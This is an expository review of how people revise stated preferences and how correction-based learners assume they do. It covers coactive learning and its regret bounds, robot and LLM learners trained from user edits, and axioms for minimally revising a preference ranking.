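# How people revise stated preferences: small steps, jumps, and what learners from corrections assume

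## What a small step in preference revision means

Preference revision is a change in what a person says they want, or in the evaluation behind what they say. As Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change*, decision theory dealt for most of its history with agents whose preferences stay fixed, and has given much attention to changing preferences only in recent years. Many computer systems now learn what a person wants from the changes the person makes to the system's output, and their designers often assume that people revise in small steps. The phrase "small steps" covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

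A woman asks an assistant program to draft an email to a colleague about available dates. The draft ends with "Best regards,", which she changes to "Thanks," before sending it. This edit comes from the instructions of *DoubleAgents* (2025), a research system that drafts plans and emails. Its language model compares the two versions, describes style edits and the occasions for them, and ignores content edits, such as a changed date. *Promptile* (2026), which suggests fragments of prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises a fragment, then raises or lowers that fragment's priority in similar contexts. Both are correction-based learners, which update their estimate of a person's preference from corrections to their own proposals. A correction is a change a person makes to a system's proposal, which the system treats as evidence that the changed version is better.

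The word "Thanks," is a stated preference, meaning something a person says or chooses when asked, whether as a rating, a price, a ranking, a choice or an edit. The underlying preference is the evaluation that a model assumes produced it. Whether such evaluations exist is disputed. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. They say many economists instead use the word as shorthand for behaviour, in which case there is no evaluation behind the edit. Some psychologists have doubts because they think people often form the preference while answering (preference construction). The distinction is still needed to describe what the learners assume, since most of them assume an evaluation that they never observe.

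### Three claims in one assumption

A designer who says that the woman revises in small steps may mean that her correction is slight, since she replaced only two words. The designer may also mean that her underlying preference changes slowly, so what she wanted last week is a good guide to what she wants today. Or the designer may mean that she, like people generally, shifts only part of the way in response to feedback. Suppose the program asks how formal the email should be on a scale from 0 to 100. She answers 30, learns that her colleagues said 70, and changes her answer to 40. She has moved a quarter of the way, a fraction that researchers who study advice call the weight of advice.

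Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose she liked formal endings until this morning, when a friend told her that they sound cold and she agreed at once. Her edit is only two words long, so the correction is slight, but her preference reversed within a minute and she adopted her friend's view completely.

Suppose her taste has been the same for ten years and the draft arrives in a style she can't stand. She deletes it and writes her own. The program shows her the colleagues' 70, and she types 70 to get rid of the question. Her underlying preference hasn't changed, yet both the correction and the shift in her answer were as large as they could be.

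Or suppose a new job makes her switch overnight from preferring long emails to preferring short ones. She cuts the draft to a third of its length. When asked for the ideal length, she says 60 words. The program recommends 100, and she settles on 80. The only part of the small-step assumption that holds here is her partial shift toward the recommendation.

The slow-preference claim also requires distinguishing drift, which is change spread over many small movements, from a jump, which is a large change between two adjacent measurements. Whether a change counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how often anyone measures it. If a taste moves one point a week, an observer who asks every week sees drift, while one who asks once a year sees a jump of 52 points.

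Existing learners combine the claims in different ways. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, assume that the user makes slight improvements and has a utility function that never changes, which is the strongest form of the slow-preference claim. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, hold the preference fixed and vary only the size of the correction, using a language model to simulate two kinds of user. Both users have the same ideal text, but the "strong" user edits a draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences, while the "weak" user edits for only a few items each time.

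The results depended a good deal on which user supplied the edits. Misra and colleagues trained a model to imitate the edited texts, then measured how much editing its new summaries needed, always as judged by the strong user. The average edit distance, relative to the length of the summary, was 0.95 before training, 0.54 after training on the strong user's edits, and 0.93 after training on the weak user's. Imitating slight corrections therefore barely improved the model, though the 0.93 figure varied a lot between the three runs. A second method used each edit only as evidence that the new version is better than the old one. Its edit distance was 0.83 with the weak user's edits but 1.08 with the strong user's, which is worse than no training. Neither method is safe to use without some idea of how complete the corrections are.

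### How slight corrections are in practice

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports how much physicians edited notes that a program drafted from clinic visits. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied a count, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. This is limited evidence that corrections tend to be slight, because individual physicians' averages ran from 1.9% to 69.3%, the median in otolaryngology was 34.4%, and the counts covered only about an eighth of the 7,545 notes that the program drafted.

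In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started 42% of them from a blank page instead of the AI draft. When they did start from the draft, they used more than 10% of its text in only 43% of cases, so only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft. A learner given only the edited drafts would miss the largest corrections, because clinicians who ignore a draft don't edit it.

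The number of words a person changes is also a poor measure of how much they minded the draft, since they may change only two words because they are content or because they are short of time. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people rate machine-written summaries for a given audience and then revise them. The correlation between a summary's rating and the amount of editing it received was −0.32, so ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in editing. One plausible reason is that the draft anchors editors, who stop at something acceptable instead of going on to what they would have written unprompted. Fatigue may be another, since in one of the conditions everybody seems to have only cut sentences.

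Even counting preferences instead of words does not settle which revisions are small. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, Lane prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees, and therefore Bowie to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie and changes nothing else, her preferences run in a circle. To stay consistent, she must also reverse at least one of the other two preferences.

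### Averages

Most evidence about the size of revisions is a mean over many people, which can make jumps look like small steps. For example, ten people might each score a draft at 50 before a program suggests 80. If three adopt the suggestion fully and seven ignore it, the mean rises to 59, which is 30% of the way to 80. The mean would be the same if all ten moved to 59.

The difference matters when predicting the next person's answer. Someone who assumes that each person moves 30% of the way will predict 59. In the group of three adopters and seven refusers, that prediction is off by 21 points for each adopter and 9 for each refuser, or 12.6 on average. Predicting no change would have been off by only 9 points on average.

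This problem also arises in the study of learning. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned in 1956 that a mean learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, and concluded that averaged data generally cannot settle the form of the individual ones. For example, people learning to sort objects by a rule may each discover it all at once but at different times, so the group's average in any block of trials mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. If ten people each go from 0 to 100 on a different one of ten days, the mean climbs by 10 points a day, even though each person's score is always either 0 or 100.

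Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam were the first to check this systematically, in 2004. In *The learning curve*, they examined the records of individual animals in conditioning experiments and found abrupt rises, often within ten trials, where the group curves were smooth. Non-learners distort the average in another way. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, the group curve levelled off close to the share of bees that ever responded, multiplied by how reliably those bees responded. If seven bees in ten never respond and the other three respond nine times in ten, the curve levels off at 27%, though no individual bee responds at that rate. This is the same arithmetic as in the example of the three adopters.

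Averaging over time also makes a sudden change in a single person look gradual. In *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe how averaging over each training session hides fast improvements within the session. Suppose a person rates a writing style at 20 every day until the Thursday of the second week, and at 80 from Friday on. The weekly means are 20, about 46 and 80, which looks like a gradual change over three weeks.

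As one remedy, Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend aligning the animals' data at the point where each animal reaches a set level of performance before averaging. This reveals shared jumps, but it can also create false ones. When the data are noisy, an animal first reaches that level partly by luck, so some step will appear there no matter how gradual the learning was.

None of this shows that individuals always jump. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats and found that responding often began late but then rose fairly gradually. In one model, the strength of learning grows smoothly from the start, and the rat responds only once that strength passes a threshold. This model fitted each rat's data as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel and his co-authors had suggested. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026), a review of how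 memory for a repeated list improves, leaves the question open for people. The pooled data rise gradually in almost every experiment, but that does not guarantee a gradual rise in any one person. To find out, an experimenter has to look at each person's record, or at least at the distribution of shifts. In the example of the ten people, that distribution would have either two heaps at 0% and 100% or one at 30%.

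### Response formats

The threshold in Harris's model is a reason to read individual records cautiously too. People record their preferences through a response format, which can make a small change in the underlying preference look like a jump or hide a real jump.

A choice between two options shows whether a change in preference reversed their ranking, but not how large the change was. For example, a person who values option A at 50 and option B at 51 will choose B. If their value for A rises by two points, they will choose A, and the record will show a complete reversal. Another person's value for A could rise from 60 to 90 while B stays at 50, and the record would show no change because they would choose A both times.

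Coarse scales behave in much the same way. Suppose each of five stars covers 20 points of underlying value. A rise from 41 to 59 leaves the rating at three stars, while a rise from 59 to 61 moves it to four. The practical effect varies. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested several rating scales on users of a recommender system and found that people rated fairly consistently from one scale to another.

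A finer measure can show change that a yes-or-no record misses. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Judged only by whether they licked, the mice took a long time to treat the tones differently, but they had begun to hesitate before licking at the wrong tone much earlier. They also told the tones apart better on occasional trials without water than on rewarded ones, so even the apparent speed of learning depended on the test conditions. These mice were learning about water, not revising tastes as people do, but the gap between what an animal has learned and what it does closely resembles the gap between underlying and stated preference.

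The older way to get a graded measure from a two-way choice is to repeat it. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had a single observer compare the same pair many times, with no "equal" allowed, and measured the proportion of times each option was chosen. His law converts that proportion into a distance. The further the proportion is from one half, the further apart the two options are, in units of the observer's own variability. If the comparison varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two-point gain that flipped the choice above moves the share of choices for A from 46% to 54%, which describes the change much better than the flip does.

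### Noise

Thurstone's method works only because people sometimes answer the same question differently. This inconsistency could also explain any revision, even if the person has changed neither their preference nor their mind about how to report it. Someone who picks A nine times in ten will give different answers to two identical questions 18% of the time, if the answers are independent. For someone who picks A six times in ten, the figure is 48%.

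Ratings also vary when people repeat them. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) uses repeated ratings of the same items on a five-star scale to study recommender systems, which predict how a person will rate a film or a product. The spread in a person's ratings of the same item sets a lower limit on prediction error, and a system whose error is already below that limit has no room to improve. The same limit applies to a system that learns from corrections. If it treats every variation as a change in preference, it will adjust to changes that never happened.

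Researchers can separate change from noise by asking some people the same question twice and telling them nothing in between. Suppose 40 people in 100 change their answer after feedback, and 25 in 100 change it without feedback. The feedback then accounts for a difference of only about 15 in 100, and most of the 40 changes are noise. The second question should come late enough that people don't simply remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

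The direction of small revisions also helps distinguish influence from noise, because noise alone would not pull ratings towards whatever number was shown. Cosley and colleagues showed users a predicted rating while they rated films, and the users' ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. According to a later set of slides on recommender systems, people who re-rated films in that study without seeing a prediction were highly consistent.

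Noise does have a direction, however, when people are selected by their first answers. If an experimenter suggests 60 only to people who answered 80 or more, their first answers were, on average, too high by chance. Many of them will come down towards 60 when asked again, even if none of them read the suggestion. Without a comparison group chosen by the same rule but given no suggestion, that drop would look like people moving part of the way towards 60.

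## Coactive learning: corrections that are slight improvements

Coactive learning is a model of how a program can learn from people who can improve a proposal but can't say what the best one would be. Shivaswamy and Joachims, who introduced it, gave the example of a search engine. Someone who types in a query couldn't write out the ideal ranking of the results, but they might click on the second and fourth, and the program can infer that they would have preferred a ranking with those two at the top. They also gave the examples of a customer who passes over a recommended film and rents a different one after browsing, and a reader who corrects parts of a machine translation.

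### One round of the model

Each round starts with a context x, such as a search query or a request for an email to a colleague. The learner proposes an object y, such as a ranking or a draft. The user's utility function U(x, y) measures how good y is in that context, but the learner never sees its values. If the user finds something better, they return it as ȳ, and the learner adjusts its estimate of what the user wants before the next round.

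A woman who ends emails to the dean with "Best regards," and emails to friends with "Thanks," can have one fixed utility function, because utility depends on the context x. Shivaswamy and Joachims suppose that she picks roughly the best of the alternatives she looks at, which may not include the best object, y∗. The learner's regret in a round is U(x, y∗) − U(x, y), the utility it loses by proposing y instead of y∗. It aims for low average regret over T rounds.

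If corrections could be arbitrarily tiny, the learner might never get anywhere, so the analysis needs a minimum size. Feedback is strictly alpha-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y∗) − U(x, y)]

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. Suppose a draft is worth 40 to the woman and the best possible email is worth 90, so the gap is 50. With α at 0.1, her edited version must be worth at least 45. With α at 0.5, it must be worth at least 65.

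People will sometimes fall short of this, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a slack term ξ, which is never negative, from the right-hand side:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y∗) − U(x, y)] − ξ

With α at 0.1, an edited version worth 42 needs a slack of 3, and one worth 38, which is worse than the draft, needs a slack of 7. Any feedback satisfies the second inequality if the slack is large enough, so the inequality describes how people give feedback only if we also assume that the slack is usually small.

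### The preference perceptron

The basic learning algorithm is the preference perceptron. It describes each object by a list of numerical features φ(x, y), which for an email might be its length, its formality and its warmth. The user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights w∗ that the learner doesn't know. The learner keeps its own weights w, which start at zero, and always proposes the object with the highest weighted sum. After a correction it makes the update

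w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

If a draft scores 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for warmth, and the edited version scores 0.3 and 0.6, the weight on formality falls by 0.5 and the weight on warmth rises by 0.4. This update doesn't require the value of α or a measure of how much better the new version is.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σξ + 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T)

where Σξ is the total slack over all T rounds, R is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and ‖w∗‖ is the length of the user's weight vector. The proof is short.

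The proof first shows that the learner's weights w grow slowly. Each update adds the difference between two vectors of length at most R, which has length at most 2R. The learner proposed y because y scored at least as high as ȳ under its current weights, so the added vector's inner product with w is never positive. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds w has length at most 2R√T.

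The next step of the proof uses the dot product of w and w∗ (the sum of the products of their matching weights), which measures how well they agree. Each update raises it by exactly U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y), the user's improvement in that round. After T rounds, the dot product equals the sum of these improvements.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the improvements total at most 2R√T‖w∗‖. By the alpha-informative condition, they also total at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining these limits and dividing by αT gives the bound. A learner that kept making bad proposals would keep receiving sizeable improvements, but the total improvement can grow no faster than √T.

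Suppose that R and ‖w∗‖ are both 1 and that there is no slack. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so the regret in a round is at most 2. If α is 0.5, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 2/(0.5 × 100) = 0.04. If α is 0.1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.2, and it takes 250,000 rounds to fall to 0.04. So corrections a fifth of the size can require 25 times as many rounds. Someone who corrected 20 drafts a day would need about 34 years to make 250,000 corrections.

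These figures are worst cases. In a simulation on ranking data, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared users at α = 1 and α = 0.1, and found that regret differed by much less than a factor of ten. They suggest that the simulated user at α = 0.1 often gave better feedback than the minimum that value requires. But they also show that no coactive learner can in general guarantee regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T, even when the user always returns the best object. In their example, each context has nothing in common with the earlier ones, so what the learner learns in one round doesn't help in the next.

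Slack is more of a problem because its part of the bound shrinks over time only if the slack itself does. Suppose a user doesn't edit any draft whose utility is within 0.1 of the best. Each time she leaves such a draft alone, the slack is α times the remaining gap. The bound divides this by α, so she adds the gap itself, up to 0.1, whatever the value of α. An edit that makes the draft worse adds more, and it weakens the guarantee most when α is small, meaning that the good corrections are small. If the edit lowers the draft's utility by 0.1, that round adds the gap plus 0.2 when α is 0.5, but the gap plus 1.0 when α is 0.1.

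### What the bound needs

The alpha-informative condition sets a minimum on how much a correction must improve the draft, but no maximum. A user who turns every draft into the best possible email satisfies it at α = 1 and at α = 0.1. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the feedback as slightly improved, but the proof doesn't require the improvements to be slight, and larger ones make the guarantee better. This part of the theory would therefore still hold if people revised in jumps.

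The condition also measures corrections in utility, so we can't infer α from the number of changed words, which is already a poor guide to how much someone minded a draft.

The proof requires a single fixed utility function, because its second stage adds up the improvements from every round against the same w∗. If the user's taste changed halfway through, her later corrections could undo the agreement that the earlier ones had built up. Counting those corrections as slack would keep the bound true but make it mostly uninformative. The model also assumes that proposals don't change what the user wants. Of the three small-step claims, then, the guarantee depends only on the slow-preference claim.

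### Evidence from search clicks

To check whether ordinary behaviour can supply usable corrections, Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. For each question, they took the first ranking the student saw and moved to the top every result the student clicked in that search or a follow-up one. Judged against relevance rankings that five assessors had made separately, the new ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries, worse on about 10% and equal on about 30%.

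Most of the ties arose because the student had clicked nothing or only the top result, which left the ranking unchanged. When clicks did change the ranking, they improved it roughly four times in five. Clicks also gave accurate feedback when the original ranking was bad, as it was for the roughly one third of students who saw Google's top ten in reverse order and another third who saw the first two results swapped.

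This is decent evidence that corrections inferred from clicks usually improve the ranking, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the model. The students never corrected a ranking themselves, since a rule built the corrections from their clicks, and assessors judged relevance in place of the students whose utility the model describes. Shivaswamy and Joachims don't estimate α, and a handful of searches per question is too few to tell whether anyone's utility function stays fixed.

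The tests of the learning algorithm itself used simulated corrections. Two of them used real people's film ratings, but the researchers programmed the corrections to be small. In one, they fitted a utility function to each of about 3,000 people's ratings, and a program answered each recommendation with the least attractive film that still satisfied a chosen α. In the other, the program returned a film rated one star higher than the recommendation.

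### Experts who make local improvements

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) adapts the model to problems that neither the program nor the user can solve outright. Its main example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the cheapest tour through a set of points. The user knows the true cost of each leg but can improve a proposed tour only by simple operations, such as removing two legs and reconnecting the pieces.

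They replace α with a minimum worthwhile gain, κ. The expert keeps applying operations as long as each raises utility by at least κ, then stops. Unlike the alpha-informative condition, this rules out corrections below a certain size. With κ at 0.1, an expert who could gain only 0.05 does nothing. The expert can also string together any number of operations, and twelve local changes can add up to a very different tour.

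The learner tries to reduce the expert's effort, which Goetschalckx and colleagues measure by the number of operations. They show that with the preference perceptron, the average effort per problem is at most 2R‖w∗‖/(κ√T). If R and ‖w∗‖ are 1 and κ is 0.1, the bound is an average of 0.2 operations per problem over 10,000 problems, or 2,000 in total. A second version multiplies each update by the number of operations the expert needed, so it learns more from big corrections. Its bound on total effort is 4R²‖w∗‖²/κ², or 400 operations with the same values, regardless of the number of problems. The expert's real effort may be larger, because the count in the proof sometimes ends before the expert has finished.

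The experiments only partly confirmed that learning more from big corrections helps. The second version did best on path planning and on ordinary tours, but the plain perceptron did better on a data set of search results. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that the first few proposals needed so many corrections that the weights took a large jump, which the later, smaller corrections were slow to refine. Limiting the expert to between 5 and 15 operations per problem helped a lot. Algorithms that change the weights by exactly enough to satisfy the latest correction did worst overall, probably because they react so strongly to noise.

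All of these experts were programs. For the search results, people had labelled each document's relevance, but a rule swapped neighbouring documents whenever the lower-ranked one scored at least two points higher. The experiments therefore don't show whether human experts stop at anything like a fixed κ.

*Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) makes corrections local in another sense. Its learner asks the user to improve one part of a large object at a time, such as one day of a week's training plan or one room of a hotel, because people may struggle to judge the whole object at once. This weakens the guarantee, because the learner approaches an object that no change to a single part could improve, although changing several parts together might.

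Their simulated users returned the worst part that still satisfied a given α, so this is a fairly direct test of how much step size matters. They call it the most critical factor in their experiments. But the effect levelled off in the hotel problem, where users at α = 0.3 taught the learner about as well as users at α = 0.5.

### Users who discover new criteria

The versions so far assume that the learner has a complete list of the features the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) drops this assumption, since people often find out what matters to them only while looking through the options. Suppose a program suggests a trip to New York with a visit to Central Park, and the user replaces the park with the Museum of Modern Art. The program can ask why. If she says she prefers indoor activities in winter, the program adds a feature for whether a trip combines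 winter with indoor activities, with an initial weight of zero.

Asking every time would be tiresome, so the program asks only when no set of weights on its existing features could explain all of the user's corrections so far. This shows that a feature is missing if the user is perfectly consistent, but otherwise it may just be noise. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that with an inconsistent user the program could end up asking after every correction, though this did not happen in their tests.

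The regret bound gains an extra term for the part of each improvement that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have. In one experiment, the critiquing learner started with two of 50 features and could ask for more. For the median user, it reached the best option after 41 rounds, having acquired about 30 features, whereas a learner that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds. Learners with a fixed set of 80% of the features or fewer never reached the best option.

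The corrections here were also simulated, by a program that found the smallest change to the proposal that raised its utility, with some random error. The smallest change doesn't necessarily give the smallest gain in utility, although Teso and colleagues say it does. In the same experiment, an option is a point on a grid and the user likes or dislikes certain rectangles, so moving the point a single square can put it in a rectangle she likes a lot and raise the utility by a large amount.

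In this model, a user who discovers a criterion still has fixed preferences, because her full list of features and weights is there from the start and only her awareness of it grows. Someone watching her corrections would have trouble telling this apart from acquiring a new preference on the spot, but the bound covers only the discovery of existing preferences.

### Corrections to robots

Because a robot arm has many joints, guiding it through a task by hand is awkward even for someone who knows how the task should go. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a user study in which people's skill at assembling something themselves had almost no correlation with their skill at guiding a robot through the same assembly. So a person's correction may fall well short of what they want simply because they can't produce a better one, which is the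 situation the alpha-informative condition describes.

Schmittle and colleagues extend the condition to many kinds of feedback, including steering corrections, choices between two actions, and rough instructions such as "avoid doors". They convert each piece of feedback into a penalty on the robot's possible actions. They assume that the action with the lowest penalty closes at least a fraction α of the gap between what the robot did and what the teacher wanted. They say that α can't be calculated in practice, because that would require knowing the teacher's true preferences.

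They tested this on a simulated car driving through simulated houses, with three programs as teachers. Each teacher intervened only when the car's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. In one house the car's loss fell close to zero within 5,000 steps. In the other two it levelled off well above zero. They attribute this to teachers that tolerated too much, like a user who doesn't bother to edit a passable draft.

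In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm while it picked up and placed objects. Each participant could pause the arm and show it a different movement. They treated the new movement as better than what the arm was about to do, but not necessarily the best possible. This is the basic idea of coactive learning, though Wang and Fitzgerald made no claim about α.

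They tested whether the values learned from these comparisons could identify where the arm was supposed to go. Comparing the two movements point by point worked well, but only when they used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. The network's average error was 0.07, where 0 is a perfect match, and the weighted sum's was 1.57. The preference perceptron and its guarantee both rely on a weighted sum, so the result is discouraging for that version of the theory, at least with the features they chose. Training also used the correct goal locations, so the network's success doesn't come from the corrections alone.

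Wang and Fitzgerald also learned values from the moments before each intervention, assuming that the arm's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. These values predicted the time left before an intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for values learned from the point-by-point comparisons. This fits the idea that people tolerate small faults and act once the problem is large enough, as Goetschalckx and colleagues assumed with κ. The evidence is only suggestive, because the data contained only movements that people corrected and can't show how often they watched a similar decline without intervening.

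Both tests used recorded data, so nobody has yet shown that a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections. The task also fixed the goal location in advance, so participants had little reason to change their minds about where the object belonged. That makes these 876 corrections easier to learn from than corrections to, say, a writing style.

### Edits to machine-written text

A user who edits a draft makes the same kind of correction as one who reorders a ranking. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) keep the sequence of context, proposal and correction, but their learner represents preferences as written descriptions instead of feature weights. It uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain an edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new request, it finds the most similar past requests,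 merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt for the next draft.

If the user changes less of the draft than a set threshold, the program doesn't infer anything from the edit and records its existing guess about the user's preference as correct. Gao and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a language model given almost no edits tends to infer that the user has no preference. But with a high threshold, changing "Best regards," to "Thanks," would count as approval of the draft, whereas coactive learning would treat it as information about what the user prefers.

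In Gao and colleagues' main evaluation, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, played the user. It had one preference for each type of document, such as playful language and short sentences for news articles, and kept it for all 200 rounds. The paper mentions that real preferences can change over time. The experimental setup also affected the size of the edits. When asked only to edit a draft, GPT-4 always changed something, even if the draft already met the preference, so the researchers had to add a separate step in which it first decided whether any edit was needed.

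Misra and colleagues, whose strong and weak simulated users appeared in the previous section, used the same tasks but proposed a different theory of edits. Their guarantee for learning by imitation assumes that the user has at least some small probability, γ, of turning any draft straight into the best response. A woman who changed two words on most days, but had a 5% chance of rewriting the email into her ideal version, could satisfy this condition. The guarantee therefore relies on occasional jumps rather than on the user improving each draft by a set fraction, as coactive learning assumes.

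A second condition concerns the direction of edits. If the ideal writer would produce version B three times as often as version A, the user must be three times as likely to edit A into B as B into A, so edits in the wrong direction can happen but must be rarer. Together, the two conditions guarantee only that a round of editing reduces the distance between the drafts and the ideal by at least a fraction γ. With γ at 0.05, the edited texts may still be 95% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and a model that learns to imitate the edited texts can end up as far away as they are. If a method uses each edit only as a comparison between two versions, its guarantee does not depend on γ. However, it needs drafts varied enough for it to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

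That matches the summary task described earlier, where imitating the weak user's edits barely helped. In the email task, however, the size of the corrections made little difference. Imitation lowered the average edit distance from about 0.5 before training to 0.42 with the strong user's edits and 0.45 with the weak user's, while the comparison method reached 0.34 with either.

Misra and colleagues also combined the two methods in a single round of training. For summaries, this did far better than either method alone, with an edit distance of 0.21 from the strong user's edits and 0.36 from the weak user's. But for emails with the weak user's edits, the distance was 0.49, about as bad as with no training. They also tried keeping several trained models and using the edits made during use to choose which one writes the next draft. In the worst of the four settings, this approach fell about 0.16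 short of the best method, practically the same as the combined training did in its worst setting. They leave a study with people to future work.

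## Changing a ranking as little as possible

In coactive learning, a correction is evidence about a fixed preference. If the preference changes, the person, or a program that records her preferences, has to decide how much of the old preference to keep. The usual answer in logic and philosophy is to keep as much as possible.

### From beliefs to preferences

The idea of changing a ranking as little as possible comes from the study of belief revision. Suppose a man believes that the library opens every weekday, that today is Monday, and that the café next door sells soup. Then he finds the library shut. He has to drop at least one of the first two beliefs, but he has no reason to change his mind about the soup. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published axioms for this kind of reasoning, usually called AGM after their initials. Under these axioms, a rational person accepts the new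 information, ends up with consistent beliefs, and gives up no more of the old ones than necessary. The man can't work out from logic alone which of the first two beliefs to drop.

Strohmaier and Messerli describe how the philosophers Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff applied this idea to preferences. Hansson proposes that the new preferences should be as similar as possible to the old ones. One simple way to measure the difference is to count the statements, such as "she likes A at least as much as B", that are true of one set but not the other. He also allows some preferences to change before others. For example, suppose Lane rereads *The Lord of the Rings* and decides it is better than *Dune*. If she has to change other preferences to stay consistent, she should change those among fantasy and science fiction before those among travel guides.

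People have several reasons to change a ranking as little as possible. First, a person who changes many preferences at once has to check that they still fit together. But finding the smallest consistent change also takes effort, and ranking everything afresh may be easier. Second, a preference can take work to form. Someone who spent months reading two long biographies before deciding which she prefers shouldn't discard that judgement lightly, though this hardly applies to a preference she formed in ten seconds. Third, her plans, and other people's arrangements with her, depend on her wanting roughly the same things next month.

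These reasons why people should revise cautiously don't show that people do, but they rest on factual claims, such as the claim that revising takes effort.

### Three films

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, give the example of a streaming service whose profile of a user ranks an arthouse film (a) above a biopic (b), and the biopic above a comedy (c). The user then reports that she prefers the comedy to the arthouse film, and the service must accept this. As with Lane's change of mind about Bowie and the Bee Gees, the new preference would make the ranking circular if nothing else changed, so the service must give up either a over b or b over c.

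Three complete rankings put c above a:

| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Old comparison kept |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | a and c, b and c | a over b |
| b, c, a | a and c, a and b | b over c |
| c, b, a | all three | none |

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The first two rankings are at distance 2 from the old one, and the third is at distance 3. Even a service that changes the ranking as little as possible must therefore reverse two of the three pairs, although the user reported only one.

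The size of the forced change depends on how far apart the two items were. If the user swaps two neighbours, nothing else has to move. If she has ranked ten films and reports that the last is better than the first, each of the eight films in between must change order with at least one of those two. Including the reversal of the first and last films, at least nine of the 45 pairs must change order.

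### Choosing what to give up

Haret and Wallner's first model returns all of the nearest rankings, here both c, a, b and b, c, a. They adapt six axioms from belief revision. The result must agree with the report. If the report doesn't conflict with the old preferences, the service combines the two. A consistent report must lead to a consistent result, and the wording of the preferences must make no difference. The last two axioms cover a second report. If some results of the first revision fit that report, revising by both reports at once must give exactly those results.

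Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders all possible rankings by closeness to the old preferences, placing those that fit the old preferences first, and picks the closest ones that agree with the report. The axioms hardly restrict what counts as close. Under the crudest measure, all different rankings are the same distance apart. A service that used this measure would discard everything it had stored about the biopic when the user made the report, and it would still satisfy all six axioms. The preference for small revisions therefore comes from choosing a finer measure, such as Kendall tau, rather than from the axioms alone.

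A web page can show only one order, so their second model chooses between two equally good answers by ranking the comparisons themselves. This follows a suggestion by the economist Amartya Sen that preferences about preferences should settle such conflicts. If the user prefers a to b more firmly than she prefers b to c, she keeps a over b, and the new ranking is c, a, b.

Suppose the old ranking also has a documentary (d) at the bottom. The service starts with the report that c is better than a, and keeps every old comparison that isn't part of a circle with it, so a, b and c all stay above d. It then goes through the neighbouring pairs of the old ranking, from the most firmly held to the least, and adds each one unless that would complete a circle. It can add a over b, but not b over c, because c is already above a and a is above b. The result is c, a, b, d.

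This model has four axioms:

- The new ranking uses only the report, comparisons from the old ranking, and what follows from them. This rules out c, b, a in the three-film example, because nobody ever ranked c over b or b over a.
- If the report contradicts itself, the old ranking stays.
- The wording of the preferences makes no difference.
- If a second report fits the ranking that the first one produced, revising by both at once gives that same ranking.

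The main theorem is that a method satisfies these axioms exactly when its results come from the procedure above, with some strict order of firmness among the neighbouring pairs. An observer can therefore infer which preferences a user holds more firmly from how she revises her ranking. If she moves to c, a, b, she holds a over b more firmly than b over c.

The theorem assumes that the procedure always produces a complete ranking, but it does so only for some reports, such as those that cover one pair. Suppose the user reports both c over a and d over b, and holds a over b most firmly. The procedure then places c above a and d, and a and d above b, but leaves the order of a and d undetermined, so reports like this need an extra rule.

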